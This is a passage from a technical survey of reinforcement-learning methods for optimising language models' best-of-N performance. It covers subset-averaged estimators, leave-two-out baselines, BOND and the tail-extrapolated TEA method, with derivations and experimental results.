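In this form every response in the group, including the worst, has the same weight, namely the group's highest score. A better form subtracts from the weight of y_i the highest score among the other N − 1 responses. That score does not depend on y_i, so the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. What remains is the amount by which y_i raises the group's maximum, which is zero unless y_i wins. Averaging over the other responses gives

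∇V_N = N · E[ s(y) ∇ log π(y) ], where s(y) = E[ max(r(y) − M_(N−1), 0) ]

and M_(N−1) is the maximum of N − 1 independent rewards. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, call s(y) the expected improvement. It equals the integral of F(t)^(N−1) over all t up to r(y), where F is the distribution function of the rewards.

The gradient of the mean reward weights each response by r(y) − μ, which rises by one for each extra point of reward. In the gradient of V_N, the weight rises at a rate of N F^(N−1). For N = 128, this rate exceeds 1 only for the top 4% of responses. The table shows the weights N · s(y) for standard normal rewards.

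| Reward | Weight for the mean | Weight for V_8 | Weight for V_128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 13.2 | 58 |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *RSPO* ("risk-seeking policy optimisation") that, for pass/fail rewards with success probability p, a correct response has weight N(1 − p)^(N−1). At N = 128, the weight is 0.19 for a prompt with p = 0.05 and 113 for one with p = 0.001. Training for V_128 therefore gives little weight to prompts that 128 attempts would almost certainly solve.

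### Averaging over subsets of a training group

A group of m responses contains many smaller groups of size k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average the gradient estimate over all of them, and Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, derive the same estimator by a different route. It takes the form

∇V_k ≈ (k/m) Σ u_i ∇ log π(y_i),

where u_i is the average maximum over all size-k groups that contain y_i.

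Sorting the rewards so that R_1 ≤ R_2 ≤ … ≤ R_m makes it unnecessary to list the groups. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. Response i is the best in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups, because its k − 1 companions must come from the i − 1 responses below it. A higher response j is the best in C(j − 2, k − 2) of the groups that contain both. Hence

u_i = [ C(i − 1, k − 1) R_i + Σ_(j>i) C(j − 2, k − 2) R_j ] / C(m − 1, k − 1).

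Take the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 with k = 2. The formula becomes u_i = [(i − 1)R_i + the sum of all higher rewards]/3, so

- u_1 = (0 + 2 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3.67
- u_2 = (2 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3.67
- u_3 = (6 + 6)/3 = 4
- u_4 = 18/3 = 6.

The calculation takes little more time than sorting the rewards, which is negligible next to generating the responses.

### The baseline problem

All four weights are positive, and the worst response has more than half the weight of the best. A poor response gets credit because it appeared alongside a good one, which Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". The effect cancels on average but adds a lot of noise to each step. When they trained a small Qwen mathematics model with the plain shared-maximum rule, its accuracy fell as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8.

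Walder and Karkhanis reduce the noise by subtracting the best reward among the other responses within each small group, as in the derivation above. In the example, the weights become 0, 0.33, 1 and 4. When no rewards are tied, Zhang and colleagues' estimator gives the same weights.

These weights still have a positive average, 1.33 here, and Takashiro and colleagues show that this constant adds avoidable noise. The usual remedy is to subtract the average weight of the other responses from each response's weight. That would bias the gradient here, because the other responses are compared with y_i, so their weights depend on R_i. Takashiro and colleagues tested this estimate on a toy problem where the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, and its error stayed roughly constant even when they averaged a million batches.

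Their fix, the leave-two-out baseline, recalculates the other weights with y_i removed from every comparison. For the response with reward 6, the other three have improvements of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 when compared only with each other. Their average is 0.67, so the advantage is 4 − 0.67 = 3.33. In general, the result is

A_i = u_i − v_i,

where v_i is the average maximum over all size-k groups that exclude y_i. These advantages sum to zero in every training group. The fix needs k ≤ m − 1, since otherwise no group of size k excludes y_i.

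| Reward | A_i, k = 1 | A_i, k = 2 | A_i, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.33 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

The k = 1 column is the GRPO advantage multiplied by 4/3. For larger k, a shortcut is to subtract the group mean from the u_i. This gives A_i multiplied by (m − k)/m, which is the same direction with a smaller step. In the example, u_4 minus the mean of the u_i is 6 − 4.33 = 1.67, half of A_4 = 3.33. If the training code also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO-Z does, the factor cancels.

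### Results of the subset methods

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 responses per prompt and varied k. The scores below are percentages on held-out problems. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the training reward was the share of unit tests passed.

| Model and test | pass@1, k = 1 | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, k = 1 | pass@16, k = 8 | pass@16, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
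| Gemma, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 58.6 |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 75.5 |

Training for k = 8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points but lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points. That drop may be avoidable, since a run that started with k = 8 and switched to k = 1 after 1,500 steps kept its pass@1 and still improved pass@k for larger k.

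On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ordinary training of Gemma 9B stalled at a pass@1 of 2%, while training with k = 8 reached 27%. Here the best-of-k objective was better even for a single response, probably because it kept the model exploring until it found solutions.

Takashiro and colleagues compared their centred advantages with Walder and Karkhanis's uncentred ones on five mathematics benchmarks, using k = 2. Centring improved average pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also report 77.4% lower gradient variance for the Llama model at the end of training, based on a proxy calculated from the optimiser's running averages.

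Bagirov and colleagues also evaluated at a much larger N than they used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with eight responses per problem and measured the expected maximum share of tests passed among 128 responses.

| Training rule | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Uncentred improvement | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
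| u_i, standardised | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| Off-policy correction | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

On all five datasets, the uncentred rule left the model worse than it was before training. Standardising the u_i, which by the shortcut above gives the centred direction, did better on all five. But standardising also changes the scale of the weights, so the improvement may not come from centring alone.

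The rule in the last row corrects for reusing responses. Training used each batch for three updates, so after the first update the responses no longer came from the current policy. The exact correction multiplies each small group's maximum by a product of k probability ratios, one per response, and would be too slow to compute. Bagirov and colleagues assume that each ratio is close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms. The resulting rule was the only one that beat the untrained model on every dataset.

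### Tail-Likelihood: training for many values of k at once

A developer may not know the deployment budget in advance. Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning, from Ramasubramanian and colleagues, avoids choosing one. For rewards between 0 and 1, it maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold,

J = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ,

where p(τ) is the probability that a response scores above τ. The logarithm has the series log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, and V_k is the integral of 1 − (1 − p(τ))^k. Substituting one into the other gives

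∇J = ∇V_1 + ½ ∇V_2 + ⅓ ∇V_3 + …

The emphasis on rare successes also comes from the logarithm. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so a threshold that one response in a thousand exceeds gets 500 times the weight of one that half of the responses exceed.

A group of m responses supports only the first m terms of the series, or m − 1 after subtracting the group mean. The method calculates the weights by dividing the credit for each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. When the responses are sorted by increasing reward, each response's weight equals the weight of the response below it plus (R_i − R_(i−1))/(m − i + 1), starting from zero.

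For the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, which the rule can use without rescaling, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 4.08. Subtracting their mean of 1.5 leaves −1.25, −0.92, −0.42 and +2.58. These are exactly a quarter of the row sums in the table of A_i for k = 1, 2 and 3, so the rule is an equal mixture of the centred best-of-k advantages that the group is large enough to estimate.

The largest reported gain came from a task in which Qwen3-1.7B rewrote C++ programs to run faster. A correct program scored its speed-up, and an incorrect one scored zero. With 16 responses per program in training, the models trained with GRPO and a similar mean-reward method learned to copy the input, which reliably scores 1. Their best-of-1024 speed-ups were 0.98 and 0.96. The Tail-Likelihood model reached 7.7, though more of its programs were incorrect. On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, Tail-Likelihood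 models needed only 4 to 8 attempts to match the mean-reward method's success rate over 1,024 attempts.

Both comparisons are with methods that had lost most of their diversity, so they are weak evidence on whether a mixture is better than a single well-chosen k. An image-localisation test did include Walder and Karkhanis's method. At equal training compute, Tail-Likelihood did about as well as that method on best-of-1024 and better on average reward.

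### Approximations to the best-of-N distribution

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) multiplies the ordinary normalised advantage by N F^(N−1), where F is estimated from the response's rank in its group. This factor measures how much more often a response would be the final output if the policy made it slightly more likely. It is only part of the exact gradient because it ignores the lower-scoring responses that would otherwise have won. Zhang and colleagues' derivation includes both effects.

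The best-of-N experiments used the protein model ProtGPT2, with a reward based on how strongly the protein repels water. In the harder of two tasks, the version trained for N = 8 averaged 5.67 for one sample, compared with 7.26 for the version with ordinary training. For the best of 32 samples, it scored 9.94, compared with 8.89. Training for N = 2 worked just as well, at 9.96, so the result supports training for a maximum in general more than matching the training N to the number of samples used later.

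Chow and colleagues train the policy to increase the true reward of the response that a verifier selects. The verifier is a learned scorer, and its score can differ from the true reward. They approximate the best-of-N distribution by multiplying each response's probability by e^(λQ), where Q is the share of the policy's responses that the response outscores and λ grows with N. The gradient makes selected responses with high true reward more likely, and makes responses that the verifier would have chosen over them less likely.

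With N = 32, this raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. A variant that used correctness for both scores raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a related variant raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. The general version needs N responses for each sample from the best-of-N distribution, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge makes it inefficient for large N.

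### Imitating best-of-N with a single response

Another family of methods trains the model to produce, in one attempt, the kind of response that best-of-N would select. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the exact best-of-N distribution. When no rewards are tied, this distribution is each response's original probability multiplied by the factor N F^(N−1) derived earlier, which depends only on the rank F of the response's reward. Any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves this distribution unchanged, so the method needs no model of the reward tail. The same distribution is the optimum of ordinary KL-penalised training with the reward log F and a penalty strength of 1/(N − 1). The logarithm mainly discourages bad responses. Moving from the 50th percentile to the top increases log F by 0.69, while moving from the 99th increases it by only 0.01.

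BOND trains on a weighted average of the KL divergences in both directions. It minimizes one through supervised fine-tuning on winning responses and the other through policy-gradient steps with the estimated log-rank as the reward. Sessa and colleagues describe two closely related methods. BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best responses with training on pairs of best and worst responses, and variational best-of-N uses only the divergence that BOND minimizes with policy gradients.

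Errors in the estimated rank become serious when N is large. At N = 128, confusing the 98th percentile with the 99th changes the target probability by a factor of 3.6. BOND avoids this by taking small steps. Selecting the best of 2 responses from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as selecting the best of 4 from the original, so seven perfect rounds of best-of-2 would reach best-of-128. The practical version needs only three responses per prompt at each step, one from the current policy and two from a slowly moving copy of it. On Gemma 7B, it achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method with any of four penalty strengths.

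BOND can reach a large N with small groups because each round samples from an already improved policy, but imitation errors can accumulate over the rounds. It also trains the model to replace best-of-128 sampling from the original policy, rather than to score highest when the developer samples 128 responses from the trained model and keeps the best.

### Why a group of m responses stops at k = m

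For pass/fail rewards with success probability p, the probability of any particular pattern of m results is a polynomial in p of degree at most m, and so is the average value of any estimate based on those results. V_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k, so if k is larger than m, no estimate can have the right average for every p. Walder and Karkhanis prove the same result. With continuous rewards, the same problem arises at every threshold when exceeding the threshold counts as a pass.

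This limit applies to information that comes from sampled rewards. When a prompt has one known correct answer, the model's probability of producing it can be computed without sampling. Ousherovitch and Tewari used this in supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B on MATH answers. Training for N = 64 raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. This direct calculation isn't available for open-ended responses scored by a reward model.

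The estimates also deteriorate before k reaches m. Only m − k + 1 responses can have a positive improvement, which for m = 16 means 15 responses at k = 2, nine at k = 8 and one at k = 16. Even after centring, the lowest k responses all receive the same advantage, as the k = 3 column of the earlier table shows. At k = m, the only positive improvement is the top response's lead over the runner-up. Li and colleagues compared this rule with GRPO in the experiment described in the first section.

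This probably explains why training for k = 16 gave a lower pass@16 than training for k = 8 in Walder and Karkhanis's results. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues fixed k = 4 and varied the group size from 4 to 32, groups of 4 did worst and groups of 32 did best. They recommend at least 2k responses per prompt, which would mean 256 for N = 128.

Some formulas can be used with an N larger than m, but they add no information about the responses that were not sampled. With 16 responses, for example, we can compute the factor N F^(N−1) for N = 128 by taking F as the share of the group with lower scores. The best response then has a factor about 6,400 times that of the second best, regardless of the gap between their scores.

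Training for a small k can still improve results at a much larger N, as the pass@256 gains from k = 2 show. But it can give too little weight to the spread of rewards, as the Gaussian formula showed. Correcting for this with only 16 responses requires an assumption about the distribution of rewards above the highest one sampled, such as a Gaussian upper tail.

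## Training on the Gaussian-tail surrogate

The simplest approach assumes that the whole reward distribution is Gaussian. V_N then equals μ + c_N σ, and a group of m responses is enough to estimate μ and σ, however large N is. Training could maximise this sum directly, but very bad responses would raise it by increasing σ. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li et al.) avoids this by building the surrogate from the upper tail alone.

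### The naive surrogate rewards bad responses

The gradient of the mean reward is E[(R − μ) ∇ log π(y)], as in GRPO. The gradient of the variance has the same form:

∇σ² = E[ ((R − μ)² − σ²) ∇ log π(y) ].

The mean also moves when the policy changes, but this has no first-order effect on the variance because deviations from the mean average zero. Dividing by 2σ gives the gradient of σ. In the gradient of μ + c_N σ, a response with reward u therefore has the weight

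A(u) = (u − μ) + (c_N/2σ)((u − μ)² − σ²).

The squared term adds the same weight to responses equally far above and below the mean. At N = 128, c_N/2 is about 1.30, so a response three standard deviations above the mean has a weight of 3 + 1.30 × 8 = 13.4, in units of σ, and one three standard deviations below has a weight of −3 + 1.30 × 8 = 7.4. Training would make this bad response more likely, because it widens the distribution. For Gaussian rewards, the worst 7% of responses have positive weights, while a response at the mean has a weight of −1.3.

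A policy could exploit this. Suppose the rewards are standard normal and the policy changes so that 1% of its responses score −10 instead. The mean falls to −0.1, but the standard deviation rises to 1.41, so the surrogate rises from 2.59 to 3.55. The true V_128 falls slightly, because about one response in each group of 128 is now wasted.

If the rewards stayed exactly Gaussian throughout training, the naive weights would give the correct average update. A wider Gaussian has more excellent responses as well as more terrible ones, so raising σ would raise V_N. But nothing in training keeps the distribution Gaussian, and a language model can learn to write bad responses more often without writing excellent ones more often.

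### The gradient of the tail surrogate

The surrogate of Li and colleagues is the prediction formula from the tail fit,

tail mean + c̃_N × tail standard deviation,

averaged over prompts, minus the usual KL penalty. It relies on the assumption that Li and colleagues introduced for prediction, that the top 2α share of rewards on each prompt is Gaussian. Responses outside the top α share do not enter the formula, so making them worse cannot raise it.

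Its gradient has one complication, which is that the threshold r at the bottom of the tail moves as the policy changes. Suppose the policy makes a response above r more likely. The tail must still contain exactly a share α of the probability, so the threshold rises slightly and responses at r drop out. For any function f of the reward, the net effect on the tail total is therefore f(u) − f(r), the contribution of the response that gains probability minus that of the responses it displaces. In symbols,

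∇E[ 1{R ≥ r} f(R) ] = E[ 1{R ≥ r} (f(R) − f(r)) ∇ log π(y) ],

where 1{R ≥ r} is 1 for responses in the tail and 0 for all others.

Let μ_α and σ_α be the tail mean and tail standard deviation. Using f(R) = R and dividing by α gives the gradient of the tail mean. Using f(R) = (R − μ_α)² gives the gradient of the tail variance, and dividing by 2σ_α converts it to that of the tail standard deviation. Together they give a response with reward u the weight

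A(u) = (1/α) · 1{u ≥ r} · [ (u − r) + (c̃_N/2σ_α)((u − μ_α)² − (r − μ_α)²) ].

Each part of the formula has a separate role:

- **The threshold indicator** gives every response below r a weight of zero, including the terrible responses that the naive surrogate favours.
- **The linear term**, u − r, raises the tail mean. It is zero at the threshold and grows with the reward.
- **The quadratic term** raises the tail standard deviation. It is positive only for responses further from the tail mean than the threshold is.

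The expression in square brackets also factors into

(u − r) · [ 1 + (c̃_N/2σ_α)(u + r − 2μ_α) ].

When c̃_N is positive, the weight is thus positive only for rewards above both r and the cut-off

u* = 2μ_α − r − 2σ_α/c̃_N.

If u* is higher than r, responses that score between r and u* have negative weights, even though they are in the top α share. This is a milder form of the naive surrogate's flaw. The scores just above the threshold lie close together, and removing some of them can spread the tail out.

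### The TEA procedure

Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA) estimates these weights from the m responses in a training group. Its defaults are α = 0.25 and N = 128.

1. Score the m responses and sort the rewards.
2. Keep the top αm responses, rounding up.
3. Take the lowest of their rewards as the threshold, and compute their mean and standard deviation. A small lower limit on the standard deviation prevents division by zero.
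4. Compute the raw weight A(u) for each response in the tail, and give all the others a raw weight of zero.
5. Replace negative weights with zero.
6. Subtract the group's average weight from every response's weight.

The results take the place of the GRPO advantages, and the rest of the training step stays the same.

Suppose the four highest rewards in a group of 16 are 6, 7, 9 and 12. The threshold is 6, the tail mean is 8.5 and the tail standard deviation is 2.29. With c̃_128 = 2.69, the coefficient of the quadratic term is 2.69/(2 × 2.29) = 0.588. For the reward of 9, the linear term is 3 and the quadratic term is 0.588 × (0.5² − 2.5²) = −3.53. Their sum is −0.53, and dividing by α = 0.25 gives a raw weight of −2.1.

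| Reward | Linear term | Quadratic term | Raw weight | Positive part | TEA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 3.53 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| 9 | 3 | −3.53 | −2.1 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 7 | 1 | −2.35 | −5.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Each of the other 12 | – | – | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |

The raw weights would make the second-best of 16 responses less likely and leave the worst unchanged. Step 5 corrects this. Only the winner in this group has a positive advantage, but that depends on how the scores are spaced. If the second-best response had scored 11 instead of 9, its raw weight would be 9.4, and the winner's would fall to 24.

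The twelve lower scores have no effect on the result if they stay below 6. Adding a constant to all 16 rewards also changes nothing. Like GRPO and unlike GRPO-Z, TEA keeps the arbitrary scale of the reward model. For Gaussian rewards, the root-mean-square size of TEA's advantages is about 3.2σ, compared with σ for GRPO, so the same KL coefficient restrains TEA less.

### Why TEA discards negative weights

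The negative weights in the example are typical. For exactly Gaussian rewards with α = 0.25 and N = 128, the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean and the cut-off u* is 1.50 standard deviations above it. About 6.6% of responses score above the cut-off. The rest of the top quarter, 18.4% of all responses, have negative raw weights, which reach −1.9σ about midway between the threshold and the cut-off. About four responses have positive weights in a group of 64, and about one in a group of 16.

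The table compares the three sets of weights for Gaussian rewards at N = 128, in units of σ. The exact weight is N times the expected improvement from the previous section.

| Reward, in σ above the mean | Exact weight | Naive surrogate | Tail surrogate, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 2.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 | 19.9 |
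| 3 | 58.2 | 13.4 | 38.2 |

The exact weight always rises with the reward, because a higher score can only increase a response's lead over the best of the others. The naive weight falls and then rises. The raw tail weight also dips, giving a response one standard deviation above the mean a lower weight than an average one. Li and colleagues present step 5 only as a way to stabilise the estimate, but it also ensures that a higher reward never lowers the weight, as with the exact gradient.

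The positive tail weights are spread over more responses than the exact weights, so they are more useful in a small group. Responses more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean get about 77% of the total exact weight, compared with 39% under TEA, and two thirds of groups of 64 contain no such response. TEA gives much more credit to good but unexceptional responses, and relies on the Gaussian assumption that a policy with more of them will also produce more exceptional ones.

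If the rewards stay exactly Gaussian as the policy changes, discarding the negative weights biases the update. The raw weights average to the correct update, ∇μ + 2.59∇σ, but without the negative weights the average for large m is about 1.24∇μ + 2.63∇σ. The standard deviation then counts 2.12 times as much as the mean, which is the right ratio for N = 36 rather than N = 128. Sampling more responses per prompt would not correct this. The benefit of discarding the negative weights is that training no longer makes responses that are better than most less likely.

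### Error from using only m responses

Li and colleagues prove error bounds for the raw weights, without steps 5 and 6. Let g be the true gradient of the tail surrogate on one prompt, and ĝ its estimate from m responses. For large enough m,

size of the bias: ‖E[ĝ] − g‖ ≤ C √(log N)/m,

variance: E‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖² ≤ C (log N)/m.

The constant C does not depend on m or N. As with the prediction method, N matters little because it enters only through c̃_N, which grows no faster than √(log N).

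The bias arises because the weights depend on an estimated threshold, mean and standard deviation. These estimates are slightly biased, and their random errors do not average out because the weight formula is nonlinear. TEA also uses the same responses to fit the tail and to form the update, so each response influences its own weight. The proof shows that removing one response changes the three estimates by only about 1/m on average, so this reuse adds a bias no larger than the one from the estimates themselves.

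For a single prompt, the random error (the square root of the variance) matters much more than the bias, because it shrinks like 1/√m while the bias shrinks like 1/m. But each training step averages over a batch of P prompts, which divides the random error by √P and doesn't reduce any bias that the prompts share, so the bias can become the larger error in a big batch.

A further result applies these bounds to a whole training run of T steps with step size γ. The average squared gradient of the surrogate over the run is at most a constant times

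(initial shortfall)/(γT) + (log N)/m² + γ(log N + β²)/P,

where the initial shortfall is the gap between the surrogate's starting value and its highest possible value. Longer training shrinks the first term, and larger prompt batches or smaller steps shrink the last. The middle term comes from the bias, and only more responses per prompt can reduce it. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped improving the surrogate, which need not happen at its maximum. To bound the shortfall in V_N itself, Li and colleagues add a condition under which any policy with a small gradient is close to the best one.

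### Prefix-TEA

Prefix-TEA reduces the bias with a generalised jackknife, which combines estimates from groups of different sizes. Suppose the estimate from n responses has a bias of b/n plus smaller terms. The estimate from n/2 responses then has a leading bias of 2b/n. Doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second cancels the leading biases, since 2b/n − 2b/n = 0, and leaves the gradient itself unchanged.

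With m = 64, Prefix-TEA computes weights four times, using the first 40, 48, 56 and all 64 responses, each time with a newly fitted tail. It then combines the four results with these coefficients:

| Responses used | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| First 40 | −1.829 |
| First 48 | −0.154 |
| First 56 | 1.043 |
| All 64 | 1.941 |

The coefficients add up to 1, so the combination still estimates the same gradient. Dividing each coefficient by its number of responses gives four numbers that add up to 0, which removes the 1/n bias. Two group sizes would be enough, but four allow smaller coefficients and so less noise. More conditions of the same kind can cancel more bias terms. With k − 1 terms cancelled, the bias is at most of order √(log N)/m^k, while the variance is still of order (log N)/m. The version above has k = 2.

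Because of the cancellation, fewer responses contribute directly to the update. Each of the first 40 responses appears in all four estimates. If its raw weight were the same in all four, the condition that removes the bias would also make its four contributions add up to zero. The update would then come entirely from the last 24 responses, whose weights Prefix-TEA multiplies by between 1.9 and 3.1. The first 40 mostly help to estimate the tail. Having fewer direct contributions is one reason to expect a noisier update than TEA's, even though the variance bounds for the two methods have the same order.

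### A synthetic test of the two estimators

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on an artificial problem where they could compute the surrogate's gradient exactly. The rewards are standard normal, and the policy has two parameters. Raising one makes all responses with rewards above 1 more likely, and raising the other does the same for rewards above 1.5. They again used α = 0.25 and N = 128, but with larger groups of 256 to 4,096 responses. The last column, calculated from the published errors, gives the number of prompts per batch at which the two methods have the same mean squared error.

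| m | Bias, TEA | Bias, Prefix-TEA | Variance, TEA | Variance, Prefix-TEA | Break-even batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0210 | 0.0150 | 0.024 | 1.144 | 5,500 |
| 512 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.012 | 0.447 | 4,600 |
| 1024 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.0061 | 0.199 | 8,500 |
| 2048 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 | 0.0031 | 0.096 | 9,300 |
| 4096 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.047 | 28,000 |

Prefix-TEA has lower bias than TEA at every group size, at least five times lower from m = 512 upward, but its variance is 30 to 48 times higher. TEA has the lower total error at every m with 2,048 prompts per batch, while Prefix-TEA has the lower total error with 65,536. Using eight group sizes instead of four cut the variance by roughly a fifth, which was not enough to change either result.

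The break-even batch grows with m over most of this range because TEA's bias is already very small for larger groups. But at m = 256, Prefix-TEA removes less than a third of the bias because the terms it does not cancel are still large. The test includes no group as small as the 64 responses that Li and colleagues use by default for language models. They think the result explains why Prefix-TEA can do worse than TEA in real training with small budgets.

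### What the theorems do not cover

The bounds apply to estimators that differ from the ones used in training:

- **Removing negative weights.** Neither theorem includes step 5. In the Gaussian case above, this step changes the average update by an amount that does not shrink as m grows, so the 1/m bound on the bias no longer holds.
- **Centring.** Neither theorem includes step 6. The group's average weight depends on the sampled rewards, so subtracting it also adds a bias.
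- **Using one group for fitting and weighting.** The theorem for TEA allows this, but the one for Prefix-TEA does not. It requires one half of the responses to fit the tail and the other half to form the update. With m = 64, the fits would use the first 16, 20, 24 and 28 responses of one half, so the smallest would rest on four tail scores. The practical version skips the split.

The bias from centring is probably harmless. If Ā is the group's average weight, centring changes the average update by −(1/m)∇E[Ā]. For Gaussian rewards E[Ā] is about 0.5σ, so with m = 64 the change is about 0.008∇σ in size, compared with the 2.63∇σ already in the update. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) introduces a similar bias by replacing an unbiased baseline with the group mean, because with pass/fail rewards the unbiased rule gives no signal when several responses in a group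 succeed. The leave-two-out baseline of Takashiro and colleagues avoids the bias for the exact best-of-k objective.

The Gaussian assumption creates a larger gap, because both theorems require the top 2α share of rewards to be exactly Gaussian on every prompt and for every policy that training might reach. The synthetic problem meets this requirement only at its starting point. The first update makes all responses with rewards above 1.5 more likely by the same factor, which creates a jump in the reward density at 1.5, so the tail is no longer Gaussian.

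The surrogate's error affects even the first update. In the synthetic problem, the exact gradient of V_128 is about (0.29, 0.33), while the tail surrogate's gradient is about (0.33, 0.49). The distance between them is 0.17, roughly eight times TEA's bias at m = 256. Prefix-TEA removes part of TEA's bias but not the surrogate's error, because it estimates the same surrogate.

Step 5, which the theorems leave out, does better here. With the negative weights removed and a large group, the average update is about (0.43, 0.48). It is 47% longer than the gradient of V_128 but points in almost exactly the same direction. The directions agree so closely partly because neither parameter changes the relative probabilities of responses above 1.5, which receive nearly all the positive weight.

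## What training on the tail surrogate achieved

Real reward distributions only approximately meet the theorems' conditions, so the evidence for TEA comes mainly from training experiments. Li and colleagues trained small open models, and TEA achieved a higher best-of-128 reward than GRPO in every setting they tried. The size of the gain and the share of it that comes from the Gaussian extrapolation are much less certain.

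### The main experiment

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 34,994 UltraFeedback prompts, with m = 64 responses per prompt. The same Skywork reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored the responses in both training and the final test. The runs differed only in their advantage rule, and all used 450 steps, the same learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.1. TEA used its defaults, α = 0.25 and a target N of 128.

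Every 25 steps, they sampled 32 responses to each of 128 validation prompts and averaged the ten highest rewards per prompt. For each method, they kept the saved model with the highest average. The final test used 256 responses to each of 250 held-out prompts. To estimate V_N, they split the responses into groups of N and averaged the highest reward from each group.

| Advantage rule | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 |
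|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 8.40 | 11.03 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO-Z | 0.45 | 9.28 | 12.00 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 12.57 | 13.72 | 14.75 |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.40 | 9.69 | 12.40 | 13.59 | 14.55 |
| Winner's lead over runner-up | −1.45 | 8.55 | 11.30 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
| Winner's lead over group mean | −1.60 | 8.31 | 11.05 | 12.21 | 13.29 |
| Best-of-32 gradient, standardised | −1.63 | 8.30 | 11.05 | 12.19 | 13.23 |
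| Chow and colleagues | −1.72 | 8.18 | 10.90 | 12.01 | 13.19 |
| Ousherovitch and Tewari | −0.80 | 8.76 | 11.40 | 12.48 | 13.48 |

At N = 128, TEA scored 1.57 points more than GRPO, with a 95% interval of 1.31 to 1.82. The best of about 51 responses from the TEA model matches the best of 128 from the GRPO model, and the best of about 90 matches the best of 128 from the GRPO-Z model, based on interpolation between the measured values of N. Prefix-TEA did slightly worse than TEA at every N, as the synthetic test would suggest for groups this small.

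TEA's best-of-128 reward was higher than GRPO's on 78% of prompts and higher than GRPO-Z's on 63%. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since TEA's responses were about 3% shorter than GRPO's.

The rule based on the best-of-32 gradient targets V_32 itself, yet it scored 9.72 at N = 32, compared with 9.80 for GRPO and 11.30 for TEA. Doubling its training group to 128 responses and targeting best-of-64 did not help. The noise in the update therefore probably mattered at least as much as the choice of objective.

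### How large the gain is

The 95% intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they leave out random differences between training runs. Li and colleagues report only one run per setting, and two of their checks give smaller gains than the main result.

The first used 500 held-out prompts, including the original 250, and TEA led by 1.34 points at N = 128. By subtraction, its lead on the 250 added prompts was about 1.1 points, below the original interval.

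The second compared GRPO, GRPO-Z, TEA and Prefix-TEA at step 450. The validation rule had picked GRPO's model from step 100, but the one from step 450 scored 0.28 points higher on the 500 prompts. TEA's lead over GRPO at N = 128 fell to 0.99. Its lead over GRPO-Z, the stronger baseline, changed much less, from 0.64 to 0.57.

### How much comes from rescaling

GRPO-Z, a much simpler change that only rescales GRPO's advantages and does not model the tail, achieved roughly half of TEA's gain over GRPO. On the original 250 prompts at N = 64, it gained 0.97 points over GRPO, which is 63% of TEA's gain of 1.54. On the 500 prompts at step 450, it achieved 46% of TEA's gain.

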